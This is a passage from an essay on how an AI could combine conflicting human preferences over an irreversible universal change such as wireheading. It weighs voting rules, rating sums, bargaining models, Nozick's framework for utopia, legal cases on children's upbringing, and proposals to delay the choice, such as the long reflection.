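Another suggestion is Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose principles without knowing their place in society or their own moral beliefs. Someone equally likely to be any of the 100 people has a 55 percent chance of being a supporter and a 45 percent chance of being an opponent. By the earlier ratings, the change is worth (0.55 × 20) − (0.45 × 60) = −16 to them, so they would reject it. A more cautious person, who considered only the worst position they could end up in, would compare −60 with 0 and also reject it.

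The example oversimplifies the choice by giving everyone's present life a score of 0. Gabriel suggests that people behind the veil might insist that AI bring the greatest benefit to whoever is worst off. If one of the 100 people were in constant agony, at −1,000, and only the universal change could end it, the cautious person would accept the change. That reason for accepting it would disappear if the AI could relieve the person in agony and leave everyone else alone. It is also unclear which ratings people behind the veil should use. Since they don't know their own moral beliefs, they can't simply favour the earlier values, and by the later values everybody gains 100 points.

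### Counting votes

If no shared principle settles the matter, people could vote. Gabriel finds majority voting attractive because it treats people as equals, lets more of them live under rules they chose, and can make a decision legitimate through public endorsement. In the running example, the change passes by 55 to 45.

The 45 opponents could not hope to win a later vote, as the losers of an ordinary vote can. Many constitutions require a two-thirds majority for major amendments, and the same rule would block this change. But it would still let 67 people who mildly favoured a change overrule 33 who were horrified by it.

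With more than two options, the result can also depend on how people count the votes. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argue that AI developers should learn from social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision, instead of inventing their own methods. They give an example with 23 voters and three unnamed options. Suppose the options are ordinary life, Pearce's redesign and universal wireheading:

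| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Ordinary life | Redesign | Wireheading |
| 4 | Ordinary life | Wireheading | Redesign |
| 9 | Redesign | Wireheading | Ordinary life |
| 4 | Wireheading | Ordinary life | Redesign |
| 2 | Wireheading | Redesign | Ordinary life |

The Borda count gives an option two points for each first choice and one for each second choice. Wireheading wins with 25 points, against 24 for the redesign and 20 for ordinary life. An instant runoff removes the option with the fewest first choices, which is wireheading, and ordinary life then beats the redesign by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs compares two options at a time. The majorities go in a circle: people prefer ordinary life to the redesign (12 to 11), the redesign to wireheading (13 to 10), and wireheading to ordinary life (15 to 8). Ranked pairs ignores the narrowest of these majorities,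 so the redesign wins.

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of ranking three or more options avoids all such trouble. He showed that one person's preferences must decide everything if the method works for any set of individual rankings, always produces a consistent overall ranking, follows any preference that everyone shares, and ranks any two options only by how people compare those two.

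Parliaments can live with circular majorities because they can vote again, but a later vote can't undo an irreversible choice. Suppose an AI held a vote between ordinary life and the redesign, which ordinary life won, and then a vote between ordinary life and wireheading. It would wirehead everyone by 15 votes to 8. A third vote would have replaced wireheading with the redesign, but by then nobody would want to hold it, so whoever set the order of the votes would have chosen the outcome.

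Halpern and colleagues describe handling such circles with a maximal lottery, which sets each option's chance so that no alternative would, on average, have a majority over the option drawn. For these 23 voters, the chances are about 64 percent for the redesign, 27 percent for ordinary life and 9 percent for wireheading. A lottery suits a chatbot that answers the same disputed question many times, because each view can get a share of the answers. A universal, irreversible change would allow only one draw, so one side would get everything.

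### Near-copies

Chatbot developers already use something close to the Borda count, because the scores they usually fit to annotators' comparisons rank responses in the same order as a Borda count would. Halpern and colleagues prove this for an idealised case with unlimited data and a separate score for every response. The method tends to favour responses that most people find acceptable over ones that some love and others hate, which seems to suit a divided population. But adding near-copies of an option can change the ranking.

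In the running example, the change beats ordinary life by 55 to 45. Now there is a third option, which is ordinary life with one extra rainy day a year. Everyone likes it slightly less than ordinary life. The supporters rank the change first, ordinary life second and the rainier life last. The opponents rank ordinary life first, the rainier life second and the change last. With two points for each first place and one for each second, ordinary life gets (45 × 2) + 55 = 145 points and the change gets 55 × 2 = 110. The change now loses, although everyone still ranks it and ordinary life in the same order as before.

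Ariel Procaccia and colleagues have proposed a correction that gives less weight to options that are similar to many others. Someone still has to decide how similar two options are, and that decision affects how much weight each receives. An opponent might regard Pearce's redesign as a mild form of wireheading, while Pearce would insist that the two are very different.

In practice, developers train one model to score all responses from shared features, because they can't set each response's score independently. This can produce a worse error. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that such a model can give the lower score to a response that every annotator prefers, because doing so fits other comparisons better.

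### Adding up ratings

The sum of the earlier ratings rejects the change that the vote accepts. The table shows how small changes in the method affect that verdict:

| How the 100 ratings are combined | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the ratings as given | 1,100 − 2,700 = −1,600 | Reject |
| Same, if the opponents' average is −24 | 1,100 − 1,080 = +20 | Accept |
| Sum after giving everyone an equal scale | 55 − 45 = +10 | Accept |
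| Same, with extinction added as a third option | 9.2 − 27 = −17.8 | Reject |
| Sum if everyone exaggerates to +100 or −100 | 5,500 − 4,500 = +1,000 | Accept |
| Median rating | +20 | Accept |

The sum is negative only if the opponents' average rating is below about −24.4, which is −1,100 divided by 45. The verdict therefore depends on whether both sides use the same unit, which we can't learn from people's choices. Someone who multiplied all their ratings by three would still make the same choices, including choices between gambles.

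One response is to rescale each person's scores so that their worst option gets 0 and their best gets 1. Each supporter then counts for +1 and each opponent for −1, and the change passes. With two options, this always gives the same result as a majority vote, because it assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake.

Adding an option changes the scales. Suppose the list also includes extinction, which everyone rates at −100. A supporter's scale then runs from −100 to +20, so the 20 points they would gain from the change are one sixth of the scale. An opponent's runs from −100 to 0, so the 60 points they would lose are six tenths. The change fails again, even though nobody was proposing extinction. The designers could therefore get either result by choosing which options to include.

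A sum also doesn't reflect how gains and losses are shared. Halpern and colleagues compare an outcome worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the rest. The totals are the same, but multiplying people's scores instead of adding them favours the equal outcome. In the running example, if everyone's present life counts as 100, the change gives each supporter 120 and each opponent 40. The product falls, so the change fails. If the opponents' average rating were −21, the change would pass by addition but still fail by multiplication. Multiplying therefore protects a minority a little better, but how much better depends on the arbitrary choice of 100.

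### Exaggeration

People who know their ratings will be added up have a reason to exaggerate. If 21 of the 55 supporters wrote +100 instead of +20, the total would rise from −1,600 to +80. The opponents could respond by writing −100, and the remaining supporters could then write +100. On a scale limited to 100 in each direction, everyone would end up at one end or the other, and the sum would give the same result as a majority vote.

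One possible remedy for exaggeration is to use the median, or middle rating, instead of the average. Conitzer and colleagues illustrate this with three people who rate a chatbot's response at 3, 6 and 6. The average is 5, but if the first person pretends to rate it at 0, the average drops to 4, closer to what they want. The median stays at 6. However, the median in the running example is +20, and it would still be +20 if each opponent rated the change at −6,000. The median resists exaggeration because it barely depends on how far ratings are from the middle. For the same reason, it doesn't reflect how much opponents would lose, even when they report it truthfully.

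### Weighting moral theories

An AI could combine moral theories instead of personal ratings, weighting each theory by the share of people who hold it. *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2025) describes the danger of "fanatical" outcomes, in which a theory with very few supporters has far too much influence. If 99 percent of people held a theory that rated the change at +20, and 1 percent held one that rated it at −10,000, the weighted total would be 19.8 − 100 = −80.2, and the 1 percent would decide the matter because their theory used larger numbers.

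Szabo and Modgil also argue that the weights should depend on the situation. In their example, a robot in a burning hospital can save either an unconscious patient or a stock of insulin. The robot has little time to predict how many diabetics will need the insulin, so Szabo and Modgil think it should give less weight to utilitarianism, which depends on such predictions. The same reasoning could apply to wireheading everyone, since predictions about a change that nobody has tried are bound to be poor.

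But adjusting the weights separately for each option can lead an AI to choose an option that every theory rates lower. Suppose a utilitarian theory rates a change at 10 and ordinary life at 8, while a theory based on rules rates them at 2 and 1. With equal weights, the change averages 6 and ordinary life 4.5. If the AI distrusts the predictions about the change and gives utilitarianism only a tenth of the weight when rating the change, its average drops to 2.8 and the AI chooses ordinary life.

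Szabo and Modgil don't think this is necessarily wrong. They compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found in every group reverses in the combined data. In this example, though, the result depends on the rule-based theory's smaller numbers. An AI that doubts a prediction has reason to be less sure of the utilitarian rating, but that doubt alone doesn't justify moving the rating towards another theory's number.

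### The parliamentary model

Bargaining lets people who feel strongly about one question give way on others in exchange for support on that one. In 2009, Nick Bostrom proposed a version of this called the parliamentary model, for a single person who doesn't know which moral theory is true. Each theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament, in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is, and the delegates bargain and vote. Arbital suggests using the model for disagreements between people, which would give everyone a delegate.

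If a simple majority decided every vote, the 55 delegates representing supporters could ignore the other 45. In the model, delegates therefore bargain as though a lottery would settle the vote, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. No lottery takes place, but because all the delegates must act as if one will, the minority has something to trade.

How much each side can demand depends on the fallback, meaning what the delegates expect if they fail to agree. Suppose that a concession on some other matter can transfer points from one side to the other without loss. The running example then gives these results:

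| If talks fail | Each supporter expects | Each opponent expects | Price of keeping ordinary life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary life continues | 0 | 0 | Nothing |
| The majority decides | +20 | −60 | At least 1,100 points |
| A person chosen at random decides | 0.55 × 20 = +11 | 0.55 × −60 = −33 | At least 605 points |

Under all three fallbacks, the parties could agree to keep ordinary life, because the opponents stand to lose more in total than the supporters stand to gain. But if the fallback is a majority decision, the opponents have to offer each supporter concessions worth at least 20 points to get this result, whereas they don't have to concede anything if ordinary life continues by default.

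If the opponents rated the change at only −20, their total loss would be 900 points, less than the supporters' gain of 1,100. The supporters could then offer the opponents enough to win their consent. The offer would have to be something the opponents value now, such as a promise to protect a forest forever, since money is no use to a person in permanent bliss. But after the change, nobody would care about the forest or the promise.

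### Cederborg's objection to a random dictator

The imaginary lottery gives each person a small chance of becoming dictator. In Thomas Cederborg's *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023), a few religious fanatics sincerely believe that everyone else is a heretic who deserves the worst possible punishment. Because the delegates must act as if each vote might win, the fanatics' votes for torture are a serious threat. The heretics' delegates would accept a guaranteed milder punishment to avoid a small chance of the worst one.

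Arbital gives an example in which 1 percent of people would use their power to inflict −100 on everyone else, while the other 99 percent would give everyone +1. If the fallback is a random dictator, an ordinary person expects (0.99 × 1) − (0.01 × 100) = 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01, so a deal that gives them 0 is an improvement. The 1 percent can therefore demand that the AI use all the world's resources as they wish, in return for not hurting anyone.

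The result gets worse as the AI becomes better at causing pain. If the harm were −1,000, an ordinary person would expect 0.99 − 10 = −9.01, and their delegate would accept a deal that left them at −9. Even if only one person in a million were a fanatic, the problem would remain if the harm were about a million times as large as the ordinary gain, and a superintelligent AI might be able to arrange that. A policy of never giving in to threats doesn't help, because the fanatics really would prefer the torture.

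Yudkowsky conceded the point in his 2023 note on Arbital. He added that anyone who couldn't reliably spot the flaw, possibly including himself, was not smart enough to build an AI that follows coherent extrapolated volition.

Other fallbacks also have problems. Cederborg points out that without the imaginary lottery, any solid majority could do whatever it liked to everyone else. Using the status quo as the fallback would remove the fanatics' threat, but a hedonist would not accept the present world, with all its suffering, as a neutral starting point. It would also favour the opponents of any change, much like Yudkowsky's rule that blocking is easier than acting.

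Cederborg would instead have the AI ignore any preference about another person unless the preference showed concern for that person's well-being or that person approved of the AI considering it. This comes close to giving each person a veto over changes to themselves, and it would stop the fanatics. It might not stop the 55 supporters of wireheading, because a sincere hedonist who wants to wirehead an unwilling neighbour is concerned for the neighbour's well-being. The rule would protect the neighbour only if it defined well-being as the neighbour does.

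### Norms for each role

All these methods are meant to turn people's preferences into one decision. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject that aim. They argue that people construct preferences from deeper reasons and values, that a single scale can't always represent those values, and that adding up preferences gives people an incentive to misreport them. They would give each AI system norms suited to its role, negotiated by everyone with a stake in that role.

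The forum post *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* (2022) describes a household robot that serves two parents, an impulsive teenager, a toddler and a grandparent with Alzheimer's disease. Their interests conflict, so the robot can't always please everyone. On Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' approach, the family could agree that the robot must keep the toddler safe, treat the grandparent with respect, and not report the teenager's private conversations to the parents. The robot wouldn't need to calculate whose preferences were strongest, and the family could accept these norms while still disagreeing about religion, politics and the good life.

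An AI doctor would similarly follow norms of medical consent. If an implant could be given to some people and not others, the AI could offer it to the 55 and would leave the 45 alone. The question of wireheading everyone would arise only for a system whose role included making such decisions for all of humanity, and people could agree never to create that role. This is a good reason to doubt that an AI has to add up everyone's preferences.

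However, the approach depends on how people would settle the norms. If everyone with a stake must agree, one person can block an agreement. If a majority can decide, the 55 could create the role that the norms were supposed to exclude. One reader who commented on the forum post was less worried about AI bought for a particular job than about AI that a research lab builds knowing it will have a huge impact on the future. Norms for doctors and household robots would not bind such a system unless its builders adopted norms for it too. Many systems that each kept to their roles could also jointly change people's values, without any one of them having made the decision.

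### Asking the public

AI developers have begun to ask the public how their systems should behave. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, then used the results to write principles and trained a model on them. The participants fell into two groups with different opinions, and the organisers kept rules that both groups supported. This method works well for finding common ground, but it would leave out any proposal that split people as wireheading does.

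In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge possible chatbot answers to questions on which people's values differ. It compared their judgments with the Model Spec, its published guidelines for how its models should behave. The participants mostly agreed with the guidelines, and OpenAI revised some of the passages where they disagreed.

In both exercises, the companies wanted advice about chatbots, which they can retrain if the advice turns out to be bad. Neither exercise asked people to choose an irreversible change for everyone. Broad agreement about what a chatbot should say is therefore weak evidence that people would agree about redesigning humanity or accept a majority's decision about it.

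Making a sample of humanity random is harder than making it large enough. If humanity were split 55 to 45, a random sample of 100 people would show a majority for the less popular side about 13 percent of the time, but a random sample of 1,000 would do so less than 0.1 percent of the time. Conitzer and colleagues also note that small children and animals may need someone to represent them, and today's children would live with a permanent change for longer than the adults who answer surveys.

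A survey about a universal change would also have to measure how strongly people feel. Halpern and colleagues explain that if each person makes only one comparison, the results look the same whether everyone is indifferent or half are passionately for and half passionately against. Under some assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to tell these cases apart. Researchers could ask people to choose between the change and ordinary life, then ask whether they would give up a year's income to get their choice. They could also tell half the participants that the change is permanent and the rest that it lasts ten years. If opposition were much stronger in the first group, the gap would show how much of the disagreement was about being unable to go back.

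## Letting each group choose for itself

Much of the difficulty in the running example comes from assuming that the change must apply to all 100 people or to none. An implant could instead go only to people who want one. Suppose the 55 supporters would rate that outcome at +15, slightly below their rating for changing everyone, because some of them want their friends and relatives to have the implant too. The 45 opponents would keep their own lives but rate the outcome at −5, because they would lose people they know or dislike what their neighbours had become.

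| Who changes | Each supporter's rating | Each opponent's rating | Sum of earlier ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone | +20 | −60 | 1,100 − 2,700 = −1,600 |
| Only the 55 supporters | +15 | −5 | 825 − 225 = +600 |

Changing only the willing gives the highest total, which would stay positive unless the opponents' average rating fell below about −18. The choice still isn't unanimous, since 45 people would prefer that nobody changed. The supporters could perhaps win them over with compensation. This would lower each supporter's rating by only about 4 points, and people who expect to live in constant pleasure have little use for their houses and savings. But changing everyone would still give a higher total under the later ratings. If the 55 rate their new lives at +100 and the others stay at −5, changing only the willing gives 5,275, compared with 10,000 for changing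 everyone.

### Nozick's framework for utopia

Robert Nozick set out a general version of this idea in the third part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the book that introduced the experience machine. He lists people as different as Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Moses and the baseball player Yogi Berra, and does not believe that one kind of society could be best for all of them. He proposes a framework in which people set up communities of many kinds, join any that will admit them, and leave when they wish, but nobody can force their ideal on others. Because its members chose to join, a community could ban certain books or make them share their property, which Nozick would not allow a state to do.

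This argument applies even if one society would be best for everyone, because Nozick doubts that anyone could identify it just by thinking. He prefers a "filter" process, in which people try out communities, abandon or modify the ones they dislike, and copy the ones that work. That is a good reason to prefer volunteers for something as untried as wireheading, since the other 45 could see what happened to them.

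However, the filter works only if dissatisfied people leave. Nozick noticed a related problem in an abstract model he used to introduce the framework. In the model, each person imagines a world and its inhabitants, who may leave for worlds they imagine themselves. Someone could cheat by imagining inhabitants who want above all to live in that world, even as "abject slaves". Nozick therefore forbids people to describe the inhabitants in ways they know would produce such a wish, but he sets no matching limit on real communities. If a community gave all its members an implant that removed the wish to leave, it would never lose anyone and would be a complete success by the filter's standard.

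### Enough for everyone

Sarma (2017), in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, points out that many conflicts depend on how much there is to share. Two people who each want an apple do not disagree if there are two apples, but they may if there is only one. Sarma argues that an AI aligned with human values would need to find outcomes everyone could accept, rather than make everyone agree, and that whether it could find them would depend on its resources. Yampolskiy (2019) treats combining people's values as a separate step in building a beneficial AI, after learning what those values are. An AI with enough resources to give each person a world of their own might avoid much of that step.

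People with wireheading implants might need little more than food, shelter and medical care, so a rich society could probably support both them and people without implants. But having enough resources for both groups doesn't resolve the disagreement if one group wants nobody to have the implants.

In *The ELYSIUM Proposal*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Roko (2024) suggests giving every person a separate utopia. An AI would represent each person, and a few rules, such as a ban on unwanted torture, would apply everywhere. Roko accepts that some people have preferences about the whole universe but thinks these matter less to them than having a place of their own. This may be true of most people, but Roko's only evidence is everyday observation.

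For the remaining conflicts, Roko suggested letting anyone block an activity in another person's world by giving up as many resources as the other person would have spent on it. Both people's resources would be destroyed, giving them a reason to negotiate. Thomas Cederborg, who criticised the parliamentary version of CEV, replied that a 55 percent majority with modest needs could use this rule to deprive everyone else of their resources. In the running example, if each person owned one unit, the supporters could give up 45 units to block everything the opponents tried to do with theirs. That would destroy 90 of the 100 units and leave the supporters with 10, which might be enough for people who want only an implant.

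### A veto over changes to one's own mind

Cederborg's main objection is that rules offer little protection against an AI that is trying to hurt someone and is cleverer than the people who wrote the rules. In his example, Bob doesn't want to hurt anyone, but he wants an ethical AI to build his utopia and believes that an ethical AI must punish heretics. Steve is a heretic. The rules forbid Bob's AI from torturing anyone or creating anyone who would not consent to exist. The AI could still create an altered version of Steve who felt a duty to exist but suffered terribly from his own thoughts. The real Steve would see this person as himself and be horrified. Roko answers that Bob's AI should have no way of knowing that Steve exists.

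Cederborg would rather have the AI ignore uncaring preferences about Steve unless Steve lets it consider them. In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, he describes this rule as giving each person "meaningful influence", but not complete control. He argues that no AI designed to do what a group wants can offer this, because billions of other people would outweigh Steve even on matters that concern only him. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* extends this criticism to a range of other proposals.

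A full veto would be stronger because it would also block well-meant preferences. Each of the 45 opponents could refuse to have their mind altered, while the 55 supporters could still alter their own.

It is less clear what an AI should do about the opponents' ratings of −5, which are mostly about other people's lives. Under Cederborg's rule, the answer would depend on their reasons. An AI would ignore an opponent who simply found wireheading disgusting, but would listen to one who thought her brother was throwing his life away. If she objected only because she would miss him, her preference would be partly about her own life, and the rule gives no clear answer. If the AI ignored all 45 ratings, the total would rise from +600 to +825. Nozick similarly argues that people do not harm us by living in ways we hate to know about, though he treats small communities differently because we can't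 avoid seeing such people there.

In 1970, Amartya Sen proved that letting people decide personal matters for themselves can produce an outcome that everyone likes less than some alternative. Suppose a clinic has one implant to offer Anna or her brother Ben. Anna would most like nobody to have it, but would rather have it herself than lose Ben to it. Ben would most like Anna to have it, because she is often in pain, but would rather have it himself than see it go unused. If each decides only about their own mind, Anna refuses and Ben accepts, although both would have preferred Anna to have it. They could avoid this by agreeing that Ben will refuse the implant if Anna accepts it. A rule that gives people a veto over changes to their own minds therefore needs to allow such agreements, which may be hard to make among millions of people.

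### When separation isn't enough

Nozick distinguishes between utopians who only want their favoured kind of community to exist, those who hope to persuade everyone to join it, and those who would use force. He expects the first two groups to support his framework. A supporter of wireheading who feels a duty to relieve all suffering could accept separation as progress but not as a permanent settlement, because the 45 and their descendants would go on suffering, as would animals, which can't choose a community.

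If the supporters wirehead themselves, they will lose interest in converting anyone. But David Pearce's redesigned humans would remain active and might come to find other people's pain intolerable, as the Super Happy People do in Yudkowsky's story. A peaceful separation could then last only until the changed group became strong enough to end it.

Some changes work only if nobody is exempt. Nozick discusses a similar problem with charity, where one person's donation may achieve little unless many others also give. He suggests that people sign contracts to contribute on condition that others do. Countries might use such a contract to give up the capacity to dehumanise enemies, since each would be safe only if the others gave it up too. If a few people refuse whatever the others do, Nozick would have the rest carry on without them, because forcing them would violate their rights. That is reasonable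 for charity, where a few missing donors make little difference. It is much less reassuring if one of the people who refuse might release a deadly virus, and that risk is the main argument for compulsory moral enhancement. *A Future Political Framework for Moral Enhancement* (Rakić and Ćirković, 2021) defends a voluntary form instead.

One group may also outcompete the other. Suppose Pearce's redesign made people healthier and more energetic, and the changed population grew by 2 percent a year while the unchanged one stayed the same size. The unchanged group's share of the total would fall from 45 percent to about 10 percent in a century. Employers might come to expect redesigned workers, and doctors might stop learning to treat ordinary depression. Nozick would say nobody had wronged the opponents, since they have no right to other people's help in living differently. But an opponent who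 had to alter her feelings to keep a job could fairly say she had lost most of the choice that separation was supposed to protect.

A group that chose wireheading would probably be weaker than one that didn't. It would depend on other people or machines for food and repairs, and if its members had no children, it would need new volunteers to survive.

### Cochlear implants

Adults may be able to choose a community, but children start life in the one their parents chose. Nozick thinks children must somehow learn about the alternatives, and admits that their communities may object. He also suggests a "genetic supermarket", in which parents would choose their children's traits within moral limits and no central authority would decide what future humans should be like. This is close to how Pearce expects his redesign to spread. It would protect parents from the state but leave children subject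 to their parents' choices.

Parents already face a milder choice of this kind over cochlear implants, which give some deaf people a sense of sound. More than nine in ten deaf children have hearing parents, and children usually learn spoken language better if they get implants early, before they can decide for themselves. In 1990, the US Food and Drug Administration approved the implants for children aged two and over, a decision that the National Association of the Deaf condemned. Many deaf people see themselves as a minority with its own language and culture, not as people with a defect, and many feared that implants would shrink their community. In 2000, the association accepted that parents could choose implants but still stressed the value of sign language.

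In 2010, John Niparko and colleagues reported on 188 children who had received cochlear implants before the age of five. Over three years, the children's spoken language improved faster than their earlier scores had predicted, especially if they had received the implants young, but on average they still lagged behind hearing children. In 2014, Kathryn Davidson and colleagues tested five children with implants who had grown up signing with deaf parents. Their spoken English was about as good as that of hearing children from signing families. A larger 2017 study by Ann Geers and colleagues found better spoken language among children whose parents had not signed with them, so researchers still disagree about how sign language affects progress in speech.

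The five children do show that someone can have a cochlear implant and still belong to a signing community. They can also remove the external part when they want silence. A child with a wireheading implant would have no comparable way to take part in both kinds of life.

The law has generally left the decision about cochlear implants to parents. In 2002, a Michigan judge refused to order implants for two deaf boys whose deaf mother had declined them, although the judge thought the boys would benefit.

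### Amish schooling

The 1972 US Supreme Court case Wisconsin v. Yoder was about how far a community may go in preparing its children for only one way of life. As Teaching American History's *Wisconsin v. Yoder* explains, Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were 16. Two Amish fathers and one from a related Mennonite church refused to send their children, aged 14 and 15, to high school because they believed it would draw the children away from their religion.

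The Court ruled for the parents. According to Oyez Oyez Oh Yay, a website about landmark court cases, Chief Justice Warren Burger found no evidence that the parents had endangered their children's health, safety or welfare. He noted that most Amish children grew up to be self-sufficient and law-abiding. Justice William O. Douglas agreed with the result only for Frieda Yoder, who had told the trial court her own views. He thought the other children should also have a chance to say what they wanted. Three of Douglas's colleagues explicitly disagreed with him, according to Foster (2009) in *Wisconsin v. Yoder (1972)*. The majority replied that the state had prosecuted the parents, not the children, so the Court did not settle what should happen when a child wants to attend high school and the parents object.

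An Amish child who leaves school at 14 can still leave the community as an adult, although finding work outside may be harder. A child who received a wireheading implant at birth would never want to leave. Burger's evidence of welfare would not reveal this loss, since redesigned or morally enhanced children might also be healthy, employed and law-abiding. Douglas proposed asking the child, which could work at 14 but not for an infant or an embryo.

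### Who would guard the right to leave

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, a central authority enforces each person's right to leave a community. The blog post *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?* describes Chandran Kukathas's objection that a minimal state is badly suited to this task. For example, the taxes needed to pay for it might ruin communities that produce little surplus. A community of wireheaded people might produce no surplus at all.

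Even a well-funded authority could only make sure that people were free to leave, and none of the 55 would. Nozick would probably accept this if they had chosen the implant freely, since he believes a free society would let people sell themselves into slavery. He adds that if everyone signed away their freedom, the framework would start working again when the next generation grew up. But this assumes that the next generation could want something different, which might not be true if parents could pass the change on to their children.

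The authority could ask the 55 whether they wanted to leave, but the implants would determine their answers. It could restore their earlier values for a while and ask again. The 55 would object, and could refuse if each person had a veto over changes to their own mind. The authority would then have to decide whether the veto belonged to the people who had chosen the implants or to the people they had become.

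## Delaying the choice and keeping it reversible

Splitting into separate communities cannot settle a dispute over a change that has to apply to everyone. But the 55 and the 45 could put off the decision while they learn more. Economists worked out in the 1970s when such a delay is worthwhile.

### The value of waiting

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop a piece of wild land. People who clear the land can't restore it if they later realise the wilderness was valuable, but if they leave it wild and it turns out to be worth little, they can still build. A planner who expects to learn more should therefore be more reluctant to build than one who doesn't. The French economist Claude Henry published a similar result the same year and called it the irreversibility effect.

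The value of the information people gain by delaying an irreversible action is now called quasi-option value. According to the OECD, it exists only when the outcome is uncertain, the action is irreversible, and people have a chance to learn more.

Suppose a change to humanity has a 70 percent chance of being worth +100 and a 30 percent chance of being worth −150. Leaving things as they are is worth 0.

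| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | (0.7 × 100) − (0.3 × 150) | +25 |
| Wait at a cost of 10, learn the truth, then choose | (0.7 × 100) + (0.3 × 0) − 10 | +60 |
| Wait at a cost of 10, get an answer that is right 80 percent of the time | 56 − 9 − 10 | +37 |
| Wait at a cost of 10, learn nothing, then act | 25 − 10 | +15 |
| Act now, and lose 15 before reversing the change if it is bad | (0.7 × 100) − (0.3 × 15) | +65.5 |

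Learning the truth raises the expected value from 25 to 70, because people can then avoid the bad outcome. Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as the delay itself lowers the expected value by less than 45. Economists measure this benefit in two ways, and *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger 2014) explains how they are related. The quasi-option value is the value of learning if people wait, here 45. The Dixit–Pindyck option value, from investment theory, is the net gain from waiting, here 60 − 25 = 35.

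The last row of the table shows that a reversible trial can be better than waiting. But such a trial works only if people would still want to undo a bad result, which rules out a wireheading implant with an ordinary off switch. Designers could instead make the implant switch itself off after a month and restore the user's earlier wishes, so that the user could judge the month from memory. During the month, the user would probably beg to keep the implant on, so everyone would have to agree beforehand to ignore that request.

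### The missing scale

The calculation assumes that people agree on which outcome is worth +100 and which is worth −150, and are only unsure which they will get. In the running example, the 55 and the 45 could know exactly what wireheading is like and still rate it at +20 and −60, respectively.

Waiting could still resolve the factual part of their disagreement. If 15 of the opponents objected only because they expected the machines to break down, a long trial on volunteers might reassure them. If they then rated the change at +20, the vote would be 70 to 30, but the ratings made before the change would still sum to (70 × 20) − (30 × 60) = −400. The remaining 30 would have learned all they could from the trial, so another ten years of it would not resolve their objections.

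The two sides would also disagree about how to interpret the trial's results, because opponents would not accept the volunteers' later approval as evidence that the new life was good.

### The long reflection

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed a delay on a much larger scale. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord divides humanity's future into three phases. People would first reach "existential security", in which the risk of extinction or a similar catastrophe is low and stays low. They would then spend a long period working out what is valuable, which Ord calls the Long Reflection. They would pursue humanity's full potential only after that. Ord wants people to be confident in the broad shape of their aims before each step that might fix the future's course, such as genetically improving human biology.

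The EA Forum's *Long reflection* places the delay before any ambitious and potentially irreversible project, such as settling space. Estimates of its length vary widely. Ord suggests centuries or more, a research agenda from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute suggests perhaps tens of thousands of years, and MacAskill once suggested perhaps a million. In an interview, MacAskill imagined 10 billion people spending 10,000 years debating what is valuable, which would be a short time for a civilisation that might last billions of years.

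MacAskill's main reason for delaying the choice is that intelligent and well-meaning people have been badly wrong about morality. Aristotle thought hard about ethics and still defended slavery. People today probably make mistakes just as serious, and an irreversible change could make them permanent.

Under coherent extrapolated volition, an AI would predict what people would conclude and leave options open where it could not predict this. In the long reflection, people would do the thinking themselves, so nobody would have to trust a model of their minds, but they would have to keep the peace for thousands of years while they thought.

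### Feasibility and coercion

In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (2020), Stocker argues that humanity could not reach this period without first making some of the choices it is meant to examine. Eliminating the risk of nuclear war might require a world government or a single dominant power, and either could be hard to undo. MacAskill hopes that the people doing the reflecting might have enhanced intelligence, but whether to enhance humans is one of the main questions they would have to consider. The same goes for extending people's lives so that they could see the end of the process.

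A second difficulty is getting everyone to wait. If the first group to settle the galaxy would gain a huge advantage, each group has a reason to start before the others do. Stocker adds that the more likely someone is to break the agreement, the less anyone else gains by keeping it. Even a tiny risk adds up over such a long period. With a 0.1 percent chance each year that someone would break it, the agreement would have about a 90 percent chance of lasting a century but only about 1 chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000 years. Stocker concludes that only authoritarian institutions could maintain the agreement.

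Stocker considers whether computers could shorten the reflection. By one estimate, all the humans who have ever lived have performed about 10³⁶ mental computations, and a computer the size of a planet could perform 10⁴² every second. If ethics were a matter of computation, such a machine might finish the reflection in days. But people might make irreversible mistakes during the years it took to build. Stocker also doubts that philosophy is a matter of computation. Great works of philosophy respond to the events and pressures of their time, so removing those pressures might make philosophers worse at their work. And if several good ways of life are incompatible, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin believed, there may be no single answer.

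In *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*, the economist Robin Hanson (2021) objects that irreversible change is normal. Many small choices by different people add up within a few decades to changes that would be enormously expensive to undo. Nobody decided to redesign every city around the car, for example, but reversing that would now be almost impossible. Preventing change of this kind for centuries would take far more control than preventing a nuclear war. Ord hopes a bare minimum of international constraints would be enough, but Hanson thinks it would take a world government.

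Hanson also thinks the reflection might never end. People who grew up in a static world of debate could come to see it as ideal, and if ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever. This is another case of later approval, because the delay itself would give people values that favour it.

In *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, a forum discussion of the essay, one reader suggested banning only changes that are irreversible in principle and allowing those that are very hard to undo. Another answered that with unlimited resources, hardly anything except extinction is irreversible. This is a serious problem for the proposal, because a wireheading implant with a working off switch is reversible in principle, so the ban would allow the change that most needs to wait. A better rule would cover any change that removes people's wish to go back, but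 its enforcers would then have to monitor religions, drugs and probably some kinds of education.

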